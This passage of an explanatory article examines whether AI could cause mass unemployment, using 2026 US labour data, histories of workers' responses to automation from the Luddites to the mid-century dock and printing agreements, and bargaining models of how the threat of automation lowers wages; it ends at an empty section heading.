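# Mass unemployment from AI: how workers and voters respond, and what bargaining power they keep

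## What would mass unemployment from AI be, and where do workers get their power?

Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs because machines or software do the work. The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term in the 1930s and called the condition "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Economists had disagreed since the early nineteenth century about whether it was temporary. Americans argued over it again in the 1930s and in the 1960s. Both times the worry faded when a war brought unemployment down, but the argument was never settled. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the dispute because it can do office and professional work that earlier machines could do only in part, and some of its developers intend it to do almost any job a person can do.

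Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because refusing a deal would hurt the other side. Workers have won much of their pay and conditions by refusing to work, or by being able to refuse, but a refusal hurts an employer only while the employer needs people. If AI could replace anyone who refused, workers facing mass unemployment would also lose one of their main ways to resist it. This is a fear about the future and does not describe any economy today.

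"Mass unemployment" has no official threshold, but Guy Berger, who writes on the US labour market, offers a usable one. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he defines persistent mass unemployment as unemployment on the scale of 2009–13 or worse, but lasting longer. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and was still close to 7% at the end of 2013.

### Partial and general displacement

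People use "AI taking jobs" to describe two different events. In partial displacement, machines take over some tasks or occupations, but employers still need human labour elsewhere. For example, a bank's software answers routine calls, and the people who used to answer them look for work in sales or nursing, often at lower pay. In general displacement, machines do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people, including sales and nursing, so human labour has little market value and dismissed workers have no other jobs to move to.

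People who disagree about how AI will affect jobs are often talking about different periods. Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, and equally confident that it will cause a great deal of unpleasant partial displacement. Wages would fall in some occupations and workers would make costly moves between jobs over years and probably decades, with little net change in employment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI and robots eventually to be able to do all intellectual and physical work. Both forecasts could be right if Hinton's describes a later period than Berger's.

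Past machinery displaced only some workers, and the reasons it left no lasting mass unemployment are fairly well understood. A machine that saves labour makes the product cheaper. Customers may then buy so much more of it that the industry needs as many workers as before. If they don't, they spend the money they save on other things, and the producers of those things hire more workers. Machines also create new work, first in building and repairing them and later in occupations nobody foresaw. Food production employed 41% of the American workforce in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and most of the people farming no longer needed, or their children, found jobs in factories, offices and hospitals. That shift took a century, and many workers displaced by machines never recovered their old earnings, such as the textile workers behind the Luddite machine-breaking of the 1810s.

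The lump-of-labour fallacy is economists' name for the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. The phrase comes from an argument about shorter working hours, and economists have since used it against fears about immigration, women entering the workforce and automation. The belief is false because the amount of work grows with what people can afford and want.

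But the standard reassurance also assumes that people will do the new work. This was true with every earlier machine because each could do only a narrow range of tasks. A power loom could not keep the mill's accounts. In general displacement, demand grows and new industries open, but their owners fill the new jobs with machines too. People might still find work, since machines could be scarce enough that their owners keep them for the most valuable tasks, but that work might not pay enough to live on. If machines are plentiful and one can do an hour of some job for two dollars, no employer has a reason to pay a person much more than that.

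Berger objects that people who forecast both very fast growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what all the extra output is for. The question is fair, but it does not settle the matter, because governments and the owners of machines can buy output too, and could spend the proceeds on more machines.

### The labour market at the end of 2026

Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026. A year earlier it was 4.5%, as Carbonaro (2026) notes in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the labour force shrank by 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. Hourly pay rose 3.0% over twelve months while prices rose about 3.7%, so the average hour of work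 bought slightly less than a year before.

This is not mass unemployment by any definition, but it is harder to say what it is. The payroll figure alone is almost uninformative, because its monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *The Employment Situation* (2026). Even the gap between the expected gain and the reported loss is smaller than that. The labour-force figure comes from a separate survey of households, which is even noisier.

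The unemployment rate has a different weakness, in that it misses many people who want a job. It counts only people who are available for work and who either have looked for it in the past four weeks or are waiting for an employer to recall them. In October another 6.0 million Americans wanted a job but did not meet these conditions, 448,000 of them because they believed there was no work for them. If AI led unemployed people to give up looking, the rate would fall, so general displacement could in principle occur alongside a low official rate.

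A better check is the share of all adults who are in work, which falls when people lose jobs whether or not they keep looking for one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 59.3% in October, with little net change since January, and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), a compilation of the official data, gives the same figure for November. So there is no sign that large numbers of people stopped working during 2026 without being counted as unemployed. Bill Adams, a bank economist whom Carbonaro quotes, attributes slow job growth to an ageing workforce and to immigration, which has held back the supply of workers.

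Low unemployment normally helps workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes an essay by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, that gives the reason: "Tighter job markets give workers options." In late 2026 unemployment was low, but pay growth was the slowest since May 2021. Employers were cautious about both firing and hiring, and workers hesitated to quit, which left them with fewer chances of better pay elsewhere. A worker's bargaining power over pay depends on what other jobs are available as well as on having a job, so AI could weaken it without raising unemployment, though nobody has shown that this happened in 2026.

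The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, has also fallen. The decline began long before current AI. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, cite official figures that put the US labour share at 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019. Economists have blamed technology, globalisation, the rise of dominant firms, weaker unions and demographic change.

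A smaller share need not mean lower pay. The average wage *w* equals the labour share *λ* times output per hour of work:

*w* = *λ* × (*Y*/*L*)

where *Y* is output and *L* is hours worked. Suppose automation cuts the share by 5%, from 60% of income to 57%, and raises output per hour by 10%. The wage goes up by about 4.5%. Autor and Kausik estimate that in the United States a 1% fall in the share raises the average wage by about 2.4%, and that the falling share accounts for some 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

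The same equation implies that further automation must lower pay at some point, because the wage is zero when the share is zero. The paper estimates that none of the twelve industrial countries it covers has reached that point. But the estimates come from decades of partial displacement, and they assume competitive markets. If powerful firms are pushing the share down, wages fall with it. The estimates are therefore good grounds for doubting that the next round of automation must cut average pay, but very little help in predicting the effects of general displacement.

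### How many jobs has AI taken?

The most direct count of layoffs due to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tallies the layoffs US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same period of 2025. Employers attributed 142,393 of them to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a brief on the firm's figures by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. That is 21% of the total and well over twice the number a year earlier. About 163.6 million Americans are employed, so the cuts attributed to AI amount to fewer than one job in a thousand.

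There were 20,992 of these cuts in November, more than sixteen times the October number, and they came mostly from outside the technology industry. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), the firm's Andy Challenger says consumer-goods makers and insurers now tie AI to long-term plans for how they organise work.

The count can be too high or too low. It includes job cuts that are only planned, some of them years away, such as Procter & Gamble's intention to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers may also blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales because that reason looks better. But the count misses jobs that companies leave empty when people retire, because companies don't announce them.

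Unfilled posts may account for most of the effect. Irwin and Brown report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its 2005–19 growth path. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million shortfall from trend is not a measure of how many jobs AI has taken, because the researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era overhiring as other possible causes.

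If employers are hiring fewer beginners, recent graduates should feel it first. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates reach the job market, among Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. It had not risen significantly relative to the same group in earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This was still true when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching, which raised the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points. Recent graduates are a small part of the household survey, so it could have missed a modest rise, though a spike of the kind some business leaders had predicted for that summer would have been hard to miss. Other studies that Fairlie and Wu cite do find sizeable declines in hiring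 of young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

AI companies have not agreed among themselves either. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact on the US labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because Amodei was making a forecast and McCrory was describing what he had observed so far.

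*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an October note by Joseph Briggs, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Assuming that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, Briggs expects it to displace up to 9% of workers during the transition and slower hiring to lower employment by a further 3%. In August 2025, the bank's displacement estimate was 6% to 7% on the same productivity assumption, within a range of 3% to 14%, so the forecast is less precise than it looks. Displaced workers could still find other jobs, and in June Briggs spoke of the economy reallocating workers to new positions.

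The note's historical finding on timing may matter more than its headline number. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk or machine operator, held steady while the economy grew, but it fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. If AI follows that pattern, steady employment in a growing economy is a poor guide to what employers will do in the next recession.

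### Where workers' power comes from

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright divided workers' power into two kinds, and Beverly Silver used the division in *Forces of Labor* (2003), a history of labour unrest around the world. Structural power comes from workers' place in production or from their scarcity. A few dozen crane operators can hold up every container in a port by stopping work. Associational power comes from organising in unions, parties or works councils (elected bodies that represent a company's staff). A hospital could replace any one cleaner within a week, but it would struggle to replace all of them on the morning their union calls a strike.

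Workers also have two sources of power as citizens, legal rights and the vote. US federal law, for example, requires most large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, even if workers have not bargained for it. Governments hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote, even though they have no labour to withhold.

Automation does not affect these four sources of power equally. A port that automates its cranes ends the operators' structural power, and may give some of it to the technicians who keep the cranes running. Partial displacement tends to shift leverage in this way, from some groups to others. General displacement would leave hardly anyone with structural power, and a strike would not hurt an employer who no longer needed the union's members. Rights and votes do not depend on being useful to an employer, but they do depend on a state that enforces the rights and respects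 the votes. States have so far needed their people's work and the taxes on it.

The first question is what workers and voters have done when machines threatened their jobs, and what they gained. History and current contracts provide much of the answer. The second is which of their methods would still work if employers, and perhaps governments, no longer needed them. No society has yet gone through general displacement of workers, so the answer has to rest on economic models and imperfect comparisons, such as states that live on oil revenue.

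## How did workers respond to earlier machines, and what decided the outcome?

English textile workers and farm labourers smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, while American miners, dockers and printers in the mid-twentieth century mostly accepted them in return for concessions. All of these groups faced partial displacement, so their experience is a poor guide to general displacement. It is more useful for judging what concessions a threatened group can win by cooperating, and when employers will grant them.

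### Machine-breaking in England, 1811–1832

The Luddites were textile workers who raided workshops and mills between 1811 and 1816 and sent threatening letters signed with the name of a legendary weaver, Ned Ludd. In the Midlands, knitters wrecked the wide knitting frames employers used to make cheap, inferior goods. In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the nap from woollen cloth, attacked machines that did their job. In Lancashire, weavers attacked steam-powered looms.

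Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that the knitters broke old frames as well as new ones, to force concessions on wages rather than to keep new machines out. He called the method "collective bargaining by riot", and it had often worked in the previous century. Northumberland miners who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s won a sizeable wage rise. After weavers in the west of England broke into employers' houses and cut up cloth in 1726–7, Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave them most of what they wanted.

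A strike was harder to organise than frame-breaking because knitters worked in scattered cottages, had no strike fund, and mostly rented their frames from the employer. Parliament had also banned unions in 1799, as Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* notes. Smashing frames stopped work even if some neighbours would have carried on, so the knitters' main threat was damage to the employer's property.

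The government sent 12,000 troops against the machine-breakers, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808, though most were militia or part-time cavalry. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged some of the convicted men and transported others to penal colonies. Hobsbawm attributes the workers' defeat to a change in government policy. In the 1720s ministers had blamed employers for provoking the weavers and had urged both parties to settle, but from the 1790s the Home Office backed the manufacturers.

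The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 had even less labour to withhold. Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, had supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one ten times. The riots began in Kent that August. Labourers burned barns, demanded higher wages and attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of the year. They signed some of their letters as the fictitious "Captain Swing", and historians call the events the Swing riots.

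*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. Caprettini and Voth used advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and official farming surveys to locate the machines, then matched them with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who feared riots may have avoided the machines, and some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at soil. Early threshing machines paid only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay kept machines away for a reason unrelated to the mood of the labourers. After adjusting for population, occupations and region, they found that a parish entirely on clay had 0.033 fewer recorded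 machines than a parish with none, and 0.214 fewer riots. Dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of one machine:

0.214 / 0.033 ≈ 6.5 extra riots

The average parish had 0.3 riots.

The evidence that threshing machines led to more riots is stronger than the estimate of how many riots each machine caused. The newspapers and surveys missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements mentioning one. If the records missed machines at the same rate everywhere, there were about nine machines for each one recorded, and the estimated effect of a single machine drops to roughly 0.7 riots. The method also assumes that clay soil affected unrest only through the machines. Clay parishes had not been calmer before 1830, which supports the assumption, but riots were so rare in those years that a modest difference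 would have been hard to detect.

The chance of finding other work seems to have mattered too. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town as in the more remote half. This is a simple correlation, but it makes sense that labourers who could leave for a mill had less reason to riot.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the Crown commuted. The labourers soon lost the wage increases they had won. But Hobsbawm wrote that the machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that technology spread more slowly for decades where there had been riots, although the abstract and conclusions of the published article omit this. Hobsbawm could not tell how much of the success was due to the labourers.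 Many employers were lukewarm about machines that were not obviously profitable, and some Wiltshire farmers set theirs out for the crowd to destroy.

### Coal: higher pay for fewer miners

John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers of America, decided to support mechanising the coal mines. In the late 1940s the United States had about 400,000 coal miners, and the coal industry was losing customers to oil. Lewis believed that miners could get higher wages and better conditions only in a mechanised industry, and that these gains were worth the loss of jobs (David 2024, *Mechanization Agreement*).

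The miners could withhold most of the country's coal. About 370,000 of them stopped work in February 1950, and by early March President Truman was telling Congress that stocks were almost exhausted and was threatening to take over the mines. According to Price (2008), in *The Impact of the Mechanization of the Coal Mining Industry*, the strike ended when employers agreed to pay miners 70 cents more a day and to raise their payment into the union's welfare fund from 20 to 30 cents per ton of coal. In January 1951, after ten days of secret talks, the employers added another $1.60 a day without a strike.

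In return, the union stopped resisting mechanisation. David dates this understanding to the 1950 contract and Price to the 1951 one. The concession was never in the published text, which helps explain the disagreement. Price found no mention of it in the full agreement printed in the union's journal or in Lewis's letter to the members. The miners knew about the raise but had little means of knowing what Lewis had conceded in return.

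The miners who kept their jobs did well. Their daily wages rose from $14.75 in 1950 to $24.25 in 1958, according to Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor’s Social Contract*. The welfare fund built ten hospitals in a region that had hardly any decent ones, and by the end of 1955 it had paid for the rehabilitation of 97,000 disabled miners, some of whom had been in bed for years.

The number of employed miners fell 70%, from 415,562 in 1950 to 124,532 in 1969, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2016), an outlet hostile to the union's leaders. Some of these jobs would have disappeared even without the new machines. One estimate from 1950 was that 300,000 miners working 200 days each could have produced that year's output, and production fell by a further 20% over the decade. But if each miner had kept digging the same amount, that fall in output would have removed only about a fifth of the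 jobs, so machines must account for much of the rest. Black miners lost their jobs first, according to e-WV's *Coal Mine Mechanization*, and dust from the new machines gave thousands of the remaining men black lung disease.

The welfare fund then failed many of the people who had lost the most. Its income depended on how much coal was mined, so the fund shrank when production fell. On a single day in 1960, it cancelled the health cards of 35,000 miners who had been out of work for more than a year, according to the magazine Southern Exposure. Two years later it put its hospitals up for sale.

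Small mines that could not afford the machines also lost. One small operator alleged that the union and the large companies had agreed to eliminate such firms. VanHofwegen's *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* summarises the dispute, which reached the Supreme Court in 1965.

### The West Coast docks: selling the work rules

Dockers could close every major American port on the Pacific. Over the years their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had used this power to win rules that created work for more men. Some rules limited the weight of each crane load or fixed the size of the gang. Others required dockers to set cargo down on the dock and pick it up again before it moved on.

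By the late 1950s employers wanted to bring in machinery and drop these rules. The union's leaders, under Harry Bridges, concluded that they could not hold out indefinitely and asked what they could get for giving up the rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the contract between the union and the employers' association, sets out what the union got in return.

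The employers gained the right to change methods, use labour-saving devices and hire only the men an operation needed. If the two sides could not agree on the size of the gang for a new method, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator decided. The dockers had to keep working during disputes, except in disputes over genuine dangers to health or safety. But employers could not impose an onerous workload on any individual, and a gang handling ordinary loose cargo still had a minimum size.

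In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund guaranteed a minimum weekly pay to dockers who lost hours because of the new methods, but not to those who lost hours because trade was slack. It also paid for retirement and other benefits. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, their entire daily contribution.

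The fund cost employers roughly a seventh of what they gained. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts the savings to shippers and the industry at about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. The dockers' full share was larger than the fund, because they also won wage increases over the same period.

The guarantee and the fund's benefits went only to "present fully registered" men. Partly registered "B men" got work only when no fully registered docker was available. They kept their ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but had no claim on the new fund, according to the encyclopedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*. The contract also promised nothing to people who might have become dockers later.

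Dockers in New York made a similar exchange in 1964, after a strike. Freeman (2021), in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, reports that their union accepted smaller gangs in stages, and that employers guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year to every docker who regularly reported for work, regardless of how much work there was. A levy on cargo covered the cost. The port had more than 35,000 registered dockers in 1954. In 1989 it had about 8,000, who moved 50% more goods, so each docker handled six to seven times as much. Shipping containers caused most of this change, although a campaign against casual hiring had begun to shrink the workforce before they arrived.

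Neither settlement ended the dispute over machines. The West Coast union struck for more than four months in 1971–72 over issues that included container work and guaranteed pay, and East Coast dockers were still negotiating over automation in 2024.

### Newspaper printers: a job for life

New York's newspaper printers had unusual control over their workplace. Their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, included the foremen of the composing rooms, where the printers set type, and publishers introduced new equipment only after negotiating with the union. Publishers could never make up the sales they lost in a strike, because a day-old newspaper is worthless.

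In the early 1960s, New York's newspaper publishers wanted to set type from punched tape and by computer. The printers' union, Local 6, struck in December 1962, and most of the city's daily papers stopped publishing for 114 days. The settlement strictly limited the use of tape, banned layoffs due to it, and gave the printers a share of the savings. When the New York Post later tried to install a typesetting computer, the union asked for half of the wages the computer would save, and the Post got rid of it, as Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported.

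By 1974 the printers could no longer stop every paper. When printers at the Daily News slowed their work, managers locked them out and produced the paper without them. Yet the printers then won their best contract. It gave lifetime jobs to 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the New York Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Each also got six months of paid leave, and those who agreed to retire got $2,500. The publishers got an unlimited right to automate and to leave posts empty when printers left. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported that union members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41.

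Earlier contracts may partly explain why the publishers paid so much when one of them could already print without its printers. According to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*, the publishers had bargained away their right to new forms of automation in 1965, so Local 6 could still demand something in return for allowing it. The Times may also have needed its printers for longer than the Daily News did, because it used Linotype machines, an older technology that cast type in metal, until July 1978. And the cost of a lifetime guarantee falls every year as the people it covers retire.

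Composing rooms emptied within a few years, and the printers' union survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America (CWA). Managers could bring out a paper even when most of the staff were on strike, and Freeman writes that this allowed the Daily News and the Post to attack their remaining unions two decades later. The CWA later reported that employers in Detroit, where printers had similar guarantees, were offering the last 90 or so printers $70,000 each to retire.

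### The automation debate of the 1960s

The dock and printing agreements covered a few well-organised groups. Without such agreements, many other Americans who feared automation looked to the government in the early 1960s.

In March 1964 a committee of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum titled "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in nuclear weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that these machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. But most people depended on a job for their income, so as jobs disappeared they would be unable to buy what the machines could make. The committee therefore asked the government to guarantee every person an adequate income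 as a right, whether or not they worked. It also proposed public works, housing and education programmes for the transition.

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress the same year. Its members included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, the head of IBM and the economist Robert Solow, and they reported in February 1966. They found that technical change had sped up, with output per hour in the private economy growing by about 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with about 2% in the decades before. But they saw no sign that it would soon eliminate jobs faster than the economy could create them. Machines helped to determine which workers lost their jobs, but the commission blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years on weak demand, which the government could correct by spending more or taxing less.

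The commission rejected the memorandum's diagnosis but proposed similar remedies. It recommended that the government employ people who could not find other work and that Congress consider a minimum income for poor families.

US unemployment fell from 5.7% in 1963 to 3.8% in 1966 and 3.5% in 1969, partly because of spending on the Vietnam War. The fall supported the commission's view and made the memorandum's forecast look wrong. But the commission had judged the machines of its own time and the decade ahead, so its evidence could not show whether a later machine could break the link between demand and jobs.

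Unions had also campaigned for a shorter working week. This was an old demand that nearly became law in 1933, when the Senate passed a thirty-hour bill. New York's construction electricians won a basic week of 25 hours in 1962, plus five hours of overtime, but other unions did not follow. Freeman notes that interest in such protections faded just as New York workers' bargaining power peaked. Jobs were so plentiful that only groups in immediate danger, such as the printers, saw a need for them.

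### What decided the outcome

Employers made concessions when workers' consent let them introduce a machine sooner or with less disruption. For example, in 1961 New York's Transit Authority planned to test a subway train without a crew. The subway workers' union threatened to stop all public transport, and it won a ban on layoffs for the length of the contract and a driver on board during the trial. The authority later abandoned the train.

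The city's elevator operators had once been as powerful. Around the end of the Second World War, they brought New York to a standstill by striking. But landlords no longer needed operators once they installed elevators that passengers could run themselves, and more than half of the city's 24,000 operator jobs disappeared between 1950 and 1970. The union won severance pay, pensions and retraining for some of the operators who lost their jobs.

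Workers at the American Safety Razor factory in Brooklyn had even less bargaining power. In 1954 their employer was moving production to Virginia rather than automating it, but the move weakened their position just as automation would have. Six hundred of them occupied the factory to try to get the company's promises in writing. The company withdrew the severance and pension payments it had already agreed to and left anyway. Six months after the closure, 74% of the members the union surveyed were still unemployed. The occupation was about as militant as American labour got in the 1950s, but it failed because the company no longer needed the factory.

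Timing also affects whether workers can resist machines, as Hobsbawm observed in the English textile trades. Employers tend to bring in machines during good years, when other jobs are easy to find and few people object. By the time bad years return, newly recruited workers are running the machines, and the experienced workers can only attack the machines from outside. A union that already controls the workplace can bargain before this happens. The miners, dockers and printers all had such unions, but the farm labourers of 1830 did not.

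The dock and printing contracts shifted much of the loss onto people who had not yet entered the trade. This suited both sides, because employers could promise lifetime jobs to a workforce that would shrink without layoffs, and the young people who would never get those jobs had no vote on the contract. Freeman calls the security that a generation of printers and dockers enjoyed "a magnificent accomplishment", and doubts that unions could have done much to save the jobs themselves. The young people had other choices, since New York's unemployment rate was 3.1% in 1969, and many manual workers hoped their children would find easier work in an office. The same kind of contract would be much harsher in an economy where the next generation could not find other work.

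Coal fits only half of this pattern. The miners were organised and could stop production, but their settlement protected only the members who kept their jobs. Lewis accepted the loss of the other jobs without consulting the miners who held them. One difference is that the dockers and printers negotiated guarantees for named groups of people, while the miners' union negotiated a wage and a payment per ton.

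The Swing riots fit the pattern worst. Labourers who had no union and could not strike kept threshing machines off many farms for years, while the croppers, who were skilled and well organised, failed to keep machines out of the mills. The likely reason is that farmers gained little from threshing machines, so even a modest risk of arson made the machines a bad investment. Mill owners had more to gain and had the army's protection. The 1974 printers are another exception, unless their old contract rights count as a way of stopping production. These cases are also a small and unrepresentative sample, because historians write more about remarkable settlements than about the many workplaces where an employer installed a machine and the workers got nothing.

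A deal is also safer when it covers the whole industry, because an employer that pays for its workers' consent has higher costs than a rival that does not. Marty Manley, a former union organiser writing in American Compass, argues that US law makes this difficult because at best it lets unions bargain with one company at a time. The West Coast dockers had a single agreement for the whole coast. The miners had a national agreement, but it did not cover non-union mines, which paid no levy to the welfare fund and could sell their coal for less. Union mines' share of the country's soft coal output fell from nearly 90% to between 70% and 75% by 1965.

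## How does the option to automate change a wage bargain?

Miners, dockers and printers bargained over machines that their employers intended to install. The option to replace a worker with a machine, called the automation threat, can also lower pay even if the employer never uses it, because an employer with that option has less to lose if pay talks fail.

### The bargaining formula

Suppose a worker and an employer can together produce output worth *y*. Each side also has a fallback, which is what it gets if they reach no deal. The worker's fallback, *f*, might be the pay in another job or an unemployment benefit. The employer's fallback, *e*, is what the employer could earn without this worker. A deal makes sense only if the output is worth more than the two fallbacks together, and the difference is the surplus:

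surplus = *y* − *f* − *e*

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing a surplus, and many economic models of wages still use it. The rule picks the wage *w* that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. If the sides are not equally strong, each gain carries a weight, *β* for the worker and 1 − *β* for the employer:

(*w* − *f*)ᵝ × (*y* − *w* − *e*)¹⁻ᵝ

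This product is largest when the worker's gain is exactly the fraction *β* of the surplus. So the wage is the worker's fallback plus the worker's share of the surplus:

*w* = *f* + *β* × (*y* − *f* − *e*)

Suppose a translator's work brings an agency $100 an hour. The translator could earn $40 elsewhere and splits the surplus equally with the agency. Without software, the agency earns nothing from the job unless the translator does it, so the surplus is $60 and the wage is $70. If software that could do the job alone, though less well, would earn the agency $30 an hour after costs, the surplus shrinks to $30 and the wage drops to $55. If the software would earn $60, no surplus is left and the translator gets $40, the same as elsewhere.

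| Software alone would earn | Surplus | Translator gets | Agency gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 | $70 | $30 |
| $30 | $30 | $55 | $45 |
| $60 | $0 | $40 | $60 |
| $80 | none, so no deal | $40 elsewhere | $80 |

In the first three rows, the translator keeps the job and produces as much as before. The wage still falls by $30, which a count of layoffs would not show. The agency uses the software only in the last row.

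Each extra dollar that the software could earn lowers the wage by *β* dollars, where *β* is the worker's share of the surplus, so workers with larger shares lose more. If the software could earn $30, the wage of a translator who gets 80% of the surplus would fall from $88 to $64, while the wage of one who gets 20% would fall from $52 to $46.

The example also overstates the translator's bargaining position by assuming that pay elsewhere stays at $40. Other agencies can buy the same software, and if that pushes pay elsewhere down to $20, the wage in the third row becomes $30. In partial displacement, the jobs that AI cannot do limit how far the fallback can drop. In general displacement there would be few such jobs, and the fallback would shrink towards whatever people could live on without work, such as savings, benefits or a basic income.

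Some bargaining theorists would dispute the second row. An agency that already keeps $30 gains nothing by switching to software that earns $30, so the translator could treat the threat to switch as a bluff. On this view, the wage stays at $70 until the software can earn more than $30, and then falls dollar for dollar, to $55 when the software earns $45 and $40 when it earns $60. Which view is right depends on when the agency can use the software. If it can run the software while the two sides are still bargaining, each day of delay costs it less, so even software that earns $30 or less lowers the wage. New York's Daily News was in this position in 1974, when its managers printed the paper during a lockout. But if the agency can use the software only after dismissing the translator for good, software that earns $30 or less should not affect the wage.

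### Leduc and Liu's model of the US labour market

The formula describes one worker and one employer. Leduc and Liu (2023), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built it into a model of the whole economy in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*. In their model, employers and job seekers need time and money to find each other. Once they meet, both would rather agree than search again, so there is a surplus to bargain over.

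In each quarter of the model, every employer with an unfilled job learns what it would cost to automate it. If the cost is lower than the gain, the employer installs a machine and stops looking for a worker. Otherwise it advertises the job, and if nobody suitable turns up, it can consider a machine again next quarter. If pay talks fail, the employer is therefore left with an unfilled job that a machine may later do. Better machines make that fallback more valuable to every employer, including those who end up hiring a person.

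The threat of automation grows in booms, when a machine's output is worth more. Workers are scarce then and would normally win big pay rises, but the growing threat holds those rises down. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to quarterly US data on unemployment, vacancies, pay and productivity from 1985 to 2018. In the fitted model, if the chance of automation had stayed constant, vacancies per unemployed person would have fluctuated 36% less relative to wages. The threat helps explain why American wages move so little when the job market tightens.

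An earlier version of the model produced a widely quoted estimate of automation's effect on the labour share, which is workers' share of income. In US businesses outside farming, that share fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 56% in 2018. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), also by Leduc and Liu, estimates that it would have been about 59.5% in 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average. By that estimate, automation accounts for half of the seven-point fall.

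The estimate depends heavily on the model. Leduc and Liu did not use a count of machines, so they inferred the amount of automation from pay, productivity and hiring. The later version also fixes workers' share of the surplus at one half for the whole period. If weaker unions reduced that share, their effect could appear in the estimate as automation.

Leduc and Liu also compared US industries, a test that depends less on the model. When computers became cheaper, industries whose tasks were easier to automate advertised more jobs and had less unemployment than other industries, while their real wages fell. This fits the model, in which employers who can fall back on a machine take less of a risk by opening a job, so they open more. It is hard to explain if machines were simply replacing people, since unemployment should then have risen. The evidence on wages is the weakest. It comes from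 twelve industries and is significant only at the 10% level, and when Leduc and Liu allowed for differences in unionisation, the estimate became larger but less precise.

A comparison of American cities offers some support for this. Henrique Basso and Omar Rachedi found that inflation responds less to unemployment in cities where employers have adopted more robots, according to National Affairs' *Real work*. Their explanation is that the threat of automation keeps wages from rising as much when unemployment is low.

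The threat to automate is at best part of the reason US pay was rising slowly in late 2026, when unemployment was low. In the model, the threat makes employers more eager to advertise jobs, but employers at that time were cautious about hiring.

### Evidence from individual pay and from German factories

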